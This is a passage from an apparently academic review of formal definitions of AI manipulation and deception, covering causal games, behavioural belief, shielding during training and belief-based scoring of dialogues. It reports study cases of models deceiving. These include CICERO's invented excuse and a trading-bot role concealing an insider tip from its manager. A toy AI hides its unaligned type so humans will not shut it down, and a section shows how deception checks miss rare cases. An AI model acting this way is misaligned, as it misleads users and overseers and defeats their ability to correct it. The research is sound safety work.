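The account can apply to systems without intentions, because Klenk suggests looking at the function of a method instead. On this view, a "watch next" button is manipulative if it is there to keep people watching and not to reveal reasons.

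This reading is very broad. The recommender in the running example learns from a score that counts only watching, so nothing it shows has the function of revealing reasons. The helpful policy, even though it gives every viewer what they want, therefore fails along with the addictive one. A developer could avoid this by also rewarding the system for revealing reasons, as the tutoring model described earlier had a separate score for sound teaching. But the developer would then have to specify what counts as a good reason.

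### A definition for language agents

Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combine several of these ideas in a definition written for AI. A language agent's communication is manipulative if:

1. The person registers something from the agent.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the agent.
3. The response results from at least one of three causes:
   - the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
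   - the person adopted a faulty mental state;
   - the person is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost if they don't do what it says.

Condition 2 separates manipulation from error. It is awkward to apply to human manipulators, whose benefit is often unclear, but developers usually know what an AI system is trained to maximise. The definition does not require intent. It covers hidden tactics as well as open ones, such as a chatbot's threat to stop talking to a user who won't comply.

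Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too broad. It includes smoking warnings, and it may include emotional stories, jokes that briefly mislead and films with a plot twist. They suggest that some entertainment might fall outside the definition if the agent makes clear that it is entertaining. They mainly defend the breadth by arguing that, for safety, it is better to know about all of this behaviour, even when it benefits the person. They leave open whether manipulation is always wrong and want to detect it so that developers can act where appropriate.

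That defence works for an audit in which people review what the definition flags, but much less well for a training penalty, which would discourage the novelist along with the con artist. Klenk makes the related criticism that joining conditions with "or" produces the false positives of every condition. It also leaves designers without a single remedy. For example, a disclaimer may address hidden influence but not pressure.

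A developer can use the reward function to determine the benefit, but not the other conditions that distinguish manipulation from ordinary communication. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as bypassing deliberation. To compute these other conditions, a developer needs a baseline to compare the person's response with.

### Removing the weakness

One option is to keep the system's policy fixed and change the modelled person:

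suspect influence = E[R | π, the person as they are] − E[R | π, the altered person]

Here π is the policy and R is the response the system gains from, for example 1 if a viewer watches and 0 if not. If the result is 0, whatever the developer changed about the person made no difference on average.

Ward and colleagues' recommender example includes an altered person, a viewer who is not tempted by addictive content. They introduced this viewer only to illustrate interventions, so using it to test for manipulation is a reconstruction. The table in the opening section shows that this viewer always watches under the helpful policy and never under the addictive one, so the helpful policy has a suspect influence of 0 and the addictive policy has 1. Each of the two mixed policies gets 0.5. "Always comedy" gets 0, which is also right, because it bores half its viewers but exploits none of them.

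Unlike the test for intent, this comparison needs no reference policy. But it can miss that the system exploits a weakness when the person also has a good reason to make the same choice. Suppose the recommender learns to show comedy fans a comedy edited to be hard to switch off. An untempted fan would watch it too, so the suspect influence is 0. To see the effect of the editing, the developer would have to measure something else, such as how long people watch.

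The developer must also decide which traits are weaknesses. An altered person with no capacity for fear would ignore smoking warnings, but would also ignore tornado warnings. If the altered person trusted nobody, all testimony would look manipulative.

A list of weaknesses is not enough, because the same rule of thumb can help or mislead a person depending on the situation. Many shoppers choose the brand they recognise. Klenk notes that relying on recognition is rational when it correlates with what the person wants to know. Suppose the recognised brand is the better one 80% of the time. If a chatbot keeps mentioning an inferior brand until the shopper recognises it, the same rule misleads them. Removing the rule from the modelled shopper would change their response in both situations. The situations differ in whether recognition is still good evidence of quality, and judging that requires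 a model of good reasoning.

### Comparing the person with an ideal reasoner

A developer could instead replace the person with an ideal reasoner who has the same information and goals, rather than removing one weakness at a time. This is also a reconstruction. The closest philosophical views are Noggle's ideals and a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Massimo Renzo, that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons.

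For beliefs, the usual ideal is a Bayesian, who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Suppose a patient thinks a diagnosis is 50% likely, and a doctor confirms it. The doctor is right 95% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. A Bayesian would move to 95%. A patient who just believes the doctor ends up close to that without deliberating, so this comparison correctly does not count ordinary testimony as manipulation.

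It also distinguishes a fair warning from an exaggerated one. Suppose the evidence puts a smoker's risk of some disease at 50%, but the smoker believes it is 20%. A frightening picture that raises this estimate to 45% brings the smoker closer to the ideal, while one that raises it to 90% overshoots by 40 percentage points. The judgment depends on the smoker's final estimate, whether or not the picture made an argument.

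In the recommender example, the ideal viewer is the same as the untempted viewer because temptation is the only weakness in the model. Real people have many weaknesses, so the developer has to decide how idealized the reasoner should be. Suppose a company hides a fee on page 38 of a contract. A reasoner with unlimited patience would find it, so the comparison flags the company. But it also flags an honest company whose contract is simply long, because that company's customers overlook things too. If the ideal reasoner has only as much time as an ordinary customer, the comparison flags neither company.

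Guilt is even harder to make precise, because no equivalent of Bayes' rule gives the right amount of guilt for cancelling lunch with a friend. Whether an open guilt trip makes someone feel guiltier than they should depends on what they did and what they owed, which is a moral question. Even for beliefs, two perfect Bayesians who start from different probabilities can reach different conclusions from the same message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists several notions of reason, including moral and prudential ones, and an account of this kind would have to choose between them.

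### Disclosing the influence

The third comparison seems to avoid this problem because it keeps the person's reasoning the same and adds to what they know. The developer asks whether the message would still work if the person knew how and why the system had chosen it.

Alan Strudler gave an informal version of this test in 2005. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that it is enough for manipulation if a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The altered person in the formula above is someone who knows about the chain. Strudler did not claim that his test covers all manipulation.

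The test works well on the remark about the friend's spotless flat, from the opening section. If the touchy partner knew why the other had mentioned it, the remark would probably start an argument instead of getting the house cleaned. Sincere testimony usually still works when the speaker's aim is known, because a doctor's wish to inform you is a reason to listen.

The banana game is a less clear case. A user who learned that GPT-4 was trying to get them to say "banana" might say it anyway. The influence would then still work after disclosure, so the hints would not count as manipulation under the test, even though the user did not know their purpose during the game.

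Open manipulation also passes the disclosure test. A guilt trip can work on people who recognise it, and disclosing the purpose of a tiring cancellation page does not make cancelling easier. Addictive content may pass for the same reason, since a gambler can know the odds and keep playing. Ward and colleagues' untempted viewer therefore differs from an informed one. To run the test on the recommender, a developer would have to add a variable for what viewers know and find out how that knowledge affects their behaviour.

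There are false alarms as well. A tutor might make a deliberate mistake for a student to catch, which works only if the student doesn't know it is deliberate. Mystery novels similarly depend on the reader's ignorance.

The test also still needs a model of good reasoning. Suppose a patient accepts a vaccine but would have refused it on learning that the clinic is paid for each dose. The disclosure might have exposed a bias in the advice, or it might have made the patient distrust sound advice. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much a reasonable person would lower their trust on hearing about the payment. The developer also has to choose what to disclose, which again raises Klenk's question about what has to be hidden.

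### The prosecutor and the judge

All three comparisons test for a flaw in the person's response. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an influencer can achieve when the response has no flaw.

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially think guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

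With no investigation, she always acquits. A perfectly accurate one would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and also does so in three out of seven cases if the defendant is innocent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

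This is just enough to convict. The investigation produces an incriminating result 60% of the time, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing only 30% are guilty. The table shows the average outcomes for 100 defendants.

| Investigation | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfectly accurate | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
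| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

No investigation could secure more convictions. A Bayesian's probabilities after the investigation must average to the 30% she started with. Since she convicts only when the probability is at least 50%, she can convict in at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of cases.

The suspect influence is 0 in all three comparisons, because the judge already is the ideal reasoner, she has no weakness to remove, and there is nothing left to disclose. Although the prosecutor clearly benefits, the definition of manipulation by Kenton and colleagues doesn't apply either, because the judge holds no false belief and no one has put her under pressure.

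Klenk's criterion gives the opposite answer, because the prosecutor chose this investigation to produce convictions, not to reveal reasons. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) disputes what he describes as the dominant view, that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert their target's rational capacities. This leaves room for manipulation that works through sound reasoning. Noggle's account is harder to apply. He counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations go on overheads. But those donors don't know that anything is missing, whereas the judge knows how weak the evidence is.

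The case for calling it manipulation is stronger if the prosecutor has a duty to find the truth. The judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, as many as she would with no investigation, but a better investigation would have let her get all of them right. Applying a rule about the quality of her reasoning cannot reveal that loss. To forbid this kind of influence, a developer would have to compare what the system told someone with the most useful thing it could have told them.

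A shopping assistant could use the same strategy. Suppose a product suits 30% of customers, the assistant knows which ones, and customers buy if they think the product is at least 50% likely to suit them. If customers trust every recommendation completely, the assistant sells the most by recommending the product to everyone. This policy fails the disclosure test, because customers who knew about it would think the product only 30% likely to suit them and would not buy.

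If the developer then allows only policies whose sales survive disclosure, the one that sells the most is the prosecutor's. The assistant recommends the product to everyone it suits and to three in seven of the others. It passes the test and sells to 60% of customers instead of all of them, but the product is still wrong for half the people who buy it.

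## When does one agent deceive another in a causal model?

The shopping assistant's customers know its policy and reason about it correctly, yet half of those who buy get the wrong product, and the assistant knew which half. To say whether it deceived them, we need a model that includes both the assistant and its customers, because each side's best choice depends on the other's.

### Structural causal games

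*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended causal models to several agents. A *structural causal game* has the same parts as the recommender's model, except that each decision and utility belongs to a particular agent. Each agent chooses a policy for its own decisions. Once all the agents have chosen, the values of the background variables determine everything that happens.

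With a single agent, we can assume it picks the policy with the highest expected score. With two, each agent's best policy depends on the other's. A common assumption is that they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

The effect of an intervention also depends on which agents know about it in advance, because only those agents can adapt their policies to it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases in which only some of the agents know, and tests for deception involve such cases. To find out why a speaker chose its words, we ask what it would do if it knew that the listener's decision was already settled. We infer what the listener believes by asking what it would do if it saw the facts while the speaker, unaware of this, kept the same policy.

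### Belief as behaviour

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition from earlier work by Ward and others that infers beliefs from behaviour. An agent believes a statement φ if:

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true;
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Under this definition of belief, someone who leaves home without an umbrella believes it will stay dry, provided they would have taken one on seeing rain. Someone who never carries an umbrella doesn't meet that condition, and Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, describe such a belief as unidentifiable from the agent's behaviour. They also point out that, under the definition, an agent cannot believe both a statement and its opposite, and cannot be wrong about something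 it observes directly.

### The three conditions

With belief defined in this way, a speaker S deceives a target T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Under the formal definition of intent given earlier, S intends T's decision if S would have done at least as well under some reference policy if that decision had been guaranteed anyway.

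The first condition excludes accidents. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades and denies it, as if covering up, but how the user would react has no effect on the coins, so the system does not intend the reaction. The second condition excludes failed attempts and lies that happen to be true, and the third excludes honest mistakes.

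Under the three conditions, the speaker has to intend the target's decision, but not the false belief behind it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner thinks. They would not count that as strategic deception, which they define as acting because of the effect on someone's mind. It is deception under the three conditions, as long as the dog would not whine at an open door. Covering such cases is useful to a developer, since a chatbot that has learned which phrases produce sales can mislead customers without representing their beliefs.

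### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own type and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this move but not the type, and decides whether to attack.

The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for making its preferred move, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak.

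Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. The honest policy is to make the preferred move. The last row shows the honest policy's payoff if the target never attacked.

| Signaller's policy | Score when strong | Score when weak | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Honest, target never attacks | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

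The signaller does best by always defending. The target then sees every signaller defend, and does best to leave them all alone, because that is right 90% of the time. These two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Now take a game in which the signaller is weak, and let φ be "the signaller is strong". With the honest policy as the reference, all three conditions hold:

1. Honesty earns less than always defending (2.8 against 2.9), but it would earn more (3.0) if the target were certain not to attack. The signaller therefore intends the target not to attack.
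2. The target does not attack, which is what it would do if it had observed a strong signaller. Had it observed a weak one, it would have attacked. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, which is false.
3. The signaller would defend whether it was strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on φ, and it does not believe φ.

In this last step, Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe it is *weak*, but the condition concerns the belief that it is strong. The signaller defends in both cases, so by the behavioural test it believes neither, even though it has observed its own type. The third condition is therefore easy to meet. A speaker who says the same thing regardless of the facts will always meet it, so excluding innocent speakers depends mostly on the test for intent.

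When the signaller is strong, defending deceives nobody, because φ is true. The policy is deceptive in one game out of ten. It lowers the target's average score to 0.9, whereas an honest signaller would let the target score 1 every time. The target cannot avoid this loss by being more suspicious, because with these payoffs, attacking signallers that defend would raise its average score only if more than half of them were weak.

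By the same reasoning, the shopping assistant deceives half of its buyers under the three conditions, although it passes the disclosure test. These buyers follow its recommendation even though the product does not suit them. They act as though they had observed that it suits them, and would not have bought it otherwise. The assistant knows that the product is unsuitable, so it does not believe that the product suits them. It also intends these extra sales, which it would not make if it recommended honestly.

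Someone could object that these buyers were not deceived, because they knew that a recommendation was right only half the time and took the chance. Similarly, the target in the war game knows that weak signallers defend too, and it correctly puts the probability that the signaller is strong at 90%. If the signaller turns out to be weak, the definition counts the target as having a false belief, even though its judgment was reasonable.

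Behavioural belief is all-or-nothing, so it also depends on the stakes. Suppose the target scored 10 instead of 1 for attacking a weak signaller. Against a signaller that always defends, attacking would then be worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, and holding back would be worth 0.9. The target would attack, and would therefore count as believing that the signaller was weak while thinking this only 10% likely. Because an agent's actions also depend on what it is willing to risk, a tester who wants to know what it thinks has to measure its probabilities separately.

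### Misleading without lying

The three conditions don't require the deceiver to make a statement. The signaller in the war game never makes one, and a true statement can meet the conditions as easily as a false one. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates three ways in which language models mislead, of which a fact-checker can catch only the first: fabricating, omitting relevant facts, and saying something technically true that misleads through framing, emphasis or implication.

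The other two may be more common. Starace and colleagues built a character to deceive players in a text-based role-playing game. In 95.8% of cases, it misdirected them with true statements and framing instead of making things up. This shows that a system can deceive while rarely saying anything false. But the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary chatbots do this, because the character was designed to deceive and the players were profiles generated by a language model.

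Forbidding lies and forbidding deception can also affect a speaker's messages differently. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic model of communication, gives the speaker one penalty for saying something untrue and another for leaving the listener with a wrong belief. Increasing the penalty for lying makes the message less biased but noisier, so the listener's belief becomes less precise. Increasing the penalty for deception makes the message more informative and its bias more predictable. A developer who penalises only false statements may therefore get vaguer answers.

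A definition of deception that covers true signals will also include some that few people object to. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker is either hard-working or lazy, and a firm's automated hiring system has information only on whether the worker went to university. A job offer is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

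Suppose half of all workers are lazy and the system hires only graduates. Everyone then goes to university, because even a lazy worker gains a net 3 by going. The system's best policy is still to hire every graduate, because doing so gains the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting them would lose it 0.5. If the reference policy is that only hard workers go to university, a lazy graduate meets all three conditions for deceiving the system about being hard-working. Most people would call this a false positive, because the degree is real. Avoiding it requires deciding what a degree is supposed to show an employer, which the causal model cannot determine.

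### False beliefs that change no decision

Under the behavioural definition, the target does not count as having a false belief if that belief would make no difference to anything the target does in the model, so no one can deceive the target about that matter.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein et al., 2023) describes a case that tests the three conditions. CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*, went offline for ten minutes during a match. When a human player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Most people would readily call that a lie, but under the three conditions CICERO did not deceive the player if the player would have made the same moves after hearing about a server failure. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have made the player more trusting. If so, it could have affected later moves, and a model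 that included those moves might count it as deception.

A companion chatbot that tells a lonely user it missed them raises the same problem. The user may never act on the claim and still mind a great deal on learning that it was false. A developer can add a decision to the model that depends on the belief, such as the user's answer to "Does this chatbot miss you when you are away?" This makes the belief identifiable, but it does not show that the chatbot intended that answer, which may be irrelevant to its reward.

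### Speakers without stable beliefs

Checking the third condition requires knowing what the speaker believed when it spoke. Smith and colleagues argue that language models' beliefs depend much more on context than those of people or animals. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, play a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents. When the President asked about a possible breach, the model denied it, but it wrote the scene like fiction, with stage directions. When told to stop role-playing, models in such scenarios almost always went back to describing themselves as Gemini. It is unclear whether the denial was an attempt to mislead anyone.

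They also told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. This time it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and the researchers conclude that the instructions had probably changed what it believed about itself. A user who asks which model they are talking to will get a false answer either way. But if Gemini now acts as though it were Qwen, and would act differently if it learned that it is not, the third condition fails and its false answer is not deception.

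Asking a model afterwards what it believed does not settle what it believed at the time, because it may report a state that never existed. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to "secretly choose" one of ten options and reply only that they were done. When later asked which one they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. The transcript up to that point was identical in every run, so no particular choice could have existed yet. When Shkolnikov instead wrote a secret choice into the prompt, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability in their later answers.

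Changing what the listener knows gives better evidence. In another of his experiments, the model plays a trading bot that has acted on a private tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had received non-public information. In one version Amy knows only what the bot has reported, and in the other she has already seen the tip. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy hadn't seen it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher, so it mattered whether the answer could mislead her. The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when he framed the question positively, but only 8 and 1 when he framed it negatively.

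Shkolnikov stresses that this does not show where the strategy came from. The model may have picked it up from its training data or from the role it was playing. The strategy's origin matters when asking whether a model has aims of its own, but it matters less for a constraint, since Amy is misled in either case.

A speaker that believes a falsehood is a bigger problem for a constraint. For example, a sales chatbot might be trained on the manufacturer's exaggerated brochures. It acts as though the headphones run for 40 hours, and would recommend a different pair if it learned that they run for 20. It can mislead every customer without deceiving any of them. Starace and colleagues would call this persuasion, because the chatbot itself operates as though the claim were true. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, warn of a more deliberate version,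 in which a system manipulates its own beliefs to satisfy a definition of honesty.

### Omissions

Silence can count as deception under the three conditions if the model includes it among the speaker's options. A customer who buys an expensive phone plan because a chatbot did not mention a cheaper one acts as though they had observed that no cheaper plan exists. As with the definition of harm, whether this counts as deception depends on the baseline policy used for comparison. The chatbot intends the sale relative to a policy of mentioning the cheaper plan, but not relative to a policy of describing only what the customer asked about, because it already follows that policy.

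None of the three conditions requires the speaker to have caused the false belief. Suppose a customer wrongly assumes that a pair of headphones is waterproof, and would not buy them otherwise. A chatbot that knows they are not waterproof offers a discount, and the customer buys them. The chatbot intentionally caused the purchase, the customer holds a false belief, and the chatbot does not share it. Under the definition, the chatbot has deceived the customer about the waterproofing, although it only lowered the price. Some people will think that it should have corrected the customer, and others that it took advantage of a mistake, which is a different wrong from deception.

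*AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, sets a narrower rule. Silence counts as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out of that response would give the user a false understanding. Human annotators can apply this rule, but they still have to judge what is material.

### Definitions that drop intent or belief

The conditions on the speaker are the hardest to check, and several rival definitions remove one or both of them.

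Ward, Toni and Belardinelli define an *incentive* to deceive, which refers to neither intentions nor beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, S has an incentive to deceive T about a fact V if:

1. T would have decided differently had S followed some policy that was worse for S;
2. S would have no such influence if T could observe V;
3. T's actual decision differs from the one it would make on observing V.

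The main example is an AI that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human interests. The AI chooses whether to help people, and a human who sees only that choice decides whether to shut it down. The AI scores 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down. It gains 1 more for acting according to its type (helping if aligned, not helping if unaligned) and loses 1 for acting against it. If the human shuts down only unhelpful AIs, an AI that always helps scores 10 on average, while one that acts according to its type scores 1. So the AI always helps, and the human never learns its type. A human who knew the type would shut down every unaligned AI, so the AI has an incentive to deceive.

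This definition covers much more than the three conditions do. In another example, an AI scores 1 for accurately predicting the position of a diamond in a vault, in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. The human has to guess whether the diamond is still there. The AI's score doesn't depend on the guess, so it isn't leaving the human uninformed in order to influence it. The AI still has an incentive to deceive by this definition, because it could have said plainly where the diamond was. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli see this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. A system without such an incentive is not deceptive in any of these ways, but a system that has one may only be hard to understand.

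Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They look for a regular pattern of false beliefs in users that follows from what the AI system was trained to achieve, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. The definition covers the headphone chatbot with the exaggerated brochures, if its developer trained it to make sales. It also covers a model that repeats common misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, because they appear in the text it learned to imitate. Shkolnikov considers the definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show why a system misled someone. A tester also needs many conversations to establish that a pattern is systematic, so the definition suits an audit better than a check on a single reply.

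The survey *AI Deception* (2025) borrows its definition from biologists' work on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the signaller, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the signaller's. As the survey says, this definition doesn't require intent, but the last condition still depends on what the signaller believes. It also compares the two beliefs with each other instead of with the facts. Suppose a chatbot acts as though a flight is on time but tells a passenger it is delayed to sell them a hotel room, and the passenger believes it and books. The definition rightly counts this as deception even if the flight turns out to be late, because the passenger's belief still differs from the chatbot's.

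The survey also separates deception from *hallucination*, in which a model makes things up by mistake. It proposes three signs that an error has become a strategy, all of which a tester can check without determining what the model intended. The error becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what people believe and do.

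*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), by contrast, defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The paper infers what the model considers true by comparing the model's answer to a question with its later answer to an easier one. Shkolnikov objects that the later answer shows only what the model favours after reading the easier question, and that a consistent pattern of errors may result from limited ability.

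*AgentDecept* avoids most of these difficulties by comparing what an agent tells the user about its task, actions or results with a log of what happened. The agent counts as deceptive if the log shows that its statements are materially misleading. The booking assistant that reported a successful booking after its tool had returned an error would therefore be deceptive, whatever it intended. An agent that trusted a corrupted tool result would not be, if it had no reason to notice the corruption.

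| Definition | Does the speaker need intent? | Does the speaker's own belief matter? | What must happen to the listener? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditions | Yes, to cause the listener's decision | Yes, it must not believe the statement | Acts on a false belief |
| Incentive to deceive | No | No | Acts differently than on seeing the truth |
| Systematic inducement of false beliefs | No | No | Forms false beliefs as part of a pattern |
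| Signalling theory | No | Yes, it must differ from the listener's | Acts in a way that benefits the speaker |
| Deliberate attempt | Yes | Yes, it must consider the belief false | Nothing |
| Misleading according to the log | No | Only for concealment, which requires knowledge | Nothing, if the report is materially misleading |

The log-based definition is the easiest of these to apply, but it works only for claims that can be checked against a log, such as an agent's claim that it ran certain tests. When a chatbot gives medical advice or describes a product, a log of its actions doesn't show whether the claim is true. An evaluator then needs another source for the facts and a way to find out what the listener came to believe.

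## Can deception and manipulation be penalised in training without being driven out of sight?

In a toy game, both the facts and the listener's beliefs are available because the designer writes down every variable and payoff. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks such a game for deception using the three conditions from the previous section, and built it into an agent's training.

### Checking every setting

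The check needs the game, the policies of the speaker and the target, a reference policy for judging intent, and a statement φ that the target might wrongly believe. It goes through every setting, which is every combination of values that the background variables can take. For each one, it works out:

1. whether the speaker intends the target's decision, relative to the reference policy;
2. whether the speaker and the target each believe φ;
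3. whether φ is true.

If the results meet all three conditions, the check stops and reports deception. A policy passes only if this happens in no setting. The check therefore flags every policy that deceives about φ under these conditions, and no others. The war game has only two settings, and a signaller that always defends fails the check in the one where it is weak.

Shielding uses the check to decide which policies an agent may learn. Training starts from a policy the developer knows is safe. The agent plays many games with random settings, and whenever training finds a better policy, the check compares it with the current one. The agent adopts the new policy only if it passes, and that policy then becomes the reference for later checks. Sahbane and colleagues hold the target's policy fixed throughout, assuming that the speaker can profit from deception so rarely that the target still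 does best to trust it.

### Two games, two remedies

In the war game, an agent trained without a safeguard learns to defend every time and scores 2.9 on average. The shielded agent learns the honest policy, which scores 2.8. An agent with a path-specific objective also learns the honest policy. In this game, that objective removes the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision. The signaller's move then cannot affect whether the target attacks, so the signaller can gain only the one point for making the move it prefers.

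The two methods give different results in the second game. The speaker sees a number X, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and a switch Y, which is on 10% of the time. The speaker then names a number, and the target hears it and bets on X. The speaker gains if the bet is right, but when the switch is on, the speaker gains more if the target bets on the number after X (0 comes after 2).

Suppose a correct bet is worth 1 to the speaker and the wrong bet it prefers is worth 2. An honest speaker scores 1 on average. A speaker that lies whenever the switch is on scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The target should still follow the lying speaker's advice, since it is right 90% of the time.

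Here, the speaker's reward depends entirely on the target's bet. If a path-specific objective removes the arrow from the speaker's message to that bet, every message scores the same, so the speaker has nothing to learn and the target learns nothing about X. Shielding rejects the lying policy but still lets the speaker gain by being believed, so the speaker learns to report X.

| Training method | War game: deceptive? | War game: performance | Number game: deceptive? | Number game: performance |
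|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Yes | Best possible | Yes | Best possible |
| Path-specific objective | No | Best honest policy | No | Worse than the best honest policy |
| Shielding | No | Best honest policy | No | Best honest policy |

The number game is a simple example of the tutor's problem, because an agent that cannot gain from influencing anyone has no reason to inform them. Shielding avoids this problem, but it needs a correct test for deception, which a path-specific objective does not. Shielding would also reject any policy that its definition wrongly classifies as deceptive, such as that of the lazy worker who goes to university.

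### Why the exact check stays in toy games

The number game has six settings. A model with 40 yes-or-no background variables has more than a trillion, and a realistic model of a conversation would need far more variables. Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of settings instead of all of them. But sampling is most likely to miss deception that is rare. If a policy deceives in one setting in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 settings has about a 37% chance of missing it. A developer would need to test about 3,000 settings for a 95% chance of catching it.

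The check also covers only one statement at a time. In the number game, the only thing to lie about is X, but nobody can list everything a chatbot might mislead a user about.

An imperfect check does more damage inside training than outside it, because training keeps producing new candidate policies. Suppose the check misses a deceptive policy 5% of the time, and training produces 50 deceptive candidates that score well. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. That policy then becomes the reference for judging the next one.

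The check can fail completely if the reference policy is deceptive. Suppose the developer of the war game had started from "always defend", believing it was safe. This policy scores the same as itself even when no outcome is guaranteed, so under the definition of intent it intends nothing and would pass the check. Shielding therefore needs a starting policy already shown to be honest by other means, and for a chatbot, the only such policy may be to say nothing. Sahbane and colleagues do not know whether training that starts from a safe policy will generally reach a good one.

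### Scoring a conversation by what the listener believes

Training a language model requires a cheaper test. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, score a conversation by how far it moves the listener from the truth. They had language models talk to each other in four tasks:

- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house.
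- A nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to live more healthily.
- A charity worker asks someone for a donation.
- Two agents bargain over a set of items.

The speaker's private instructions contained the relevant facts, such as the true features of the house. The researchers gave the listener no reason to suspect deception. Another model with access to the true facts then acted as a judge.

The study compared five scores to see which best matched human judgement. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive).

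| Score | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's turns that the judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating of each turn, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of turns that contain false information | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change from turn to turn, in any direction | 0.738 |
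| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.788 |

Belief misalignment performed best, although 60 dialogues are too few to be confident that it beats deceptive regret. A better reason to prefer it is that deceptive regret counts any change of mind, so a tutor who corrects a student's mistakes gets a high score.

To calculate belief misalignment, the researchers write each fact i as φᵢ, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A language model estimates bᵢ, the probability that the listener gives the statement, before and after the conversation. With n turns by the speaker, the score is

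(1/n) × (Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ before|)

where each sum runs over all the facts. The first sum is the listener's total error at the end, and the second is the total error at the start. The score is positive if the conversation left the listener worse informed and negative if it left them better informed. Abdulhai and colleagues then normalise the results to run from 0 to 1, so a reported 0.41 does not mean that 41% of anything was deceptive.

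### How often the models deceived

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models behaved deceptively in about 26% of turns without being asked to. Explicit instructions to deceive raised deceptiveness by up to 31%. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer, still deceived at an average rate of 43%.

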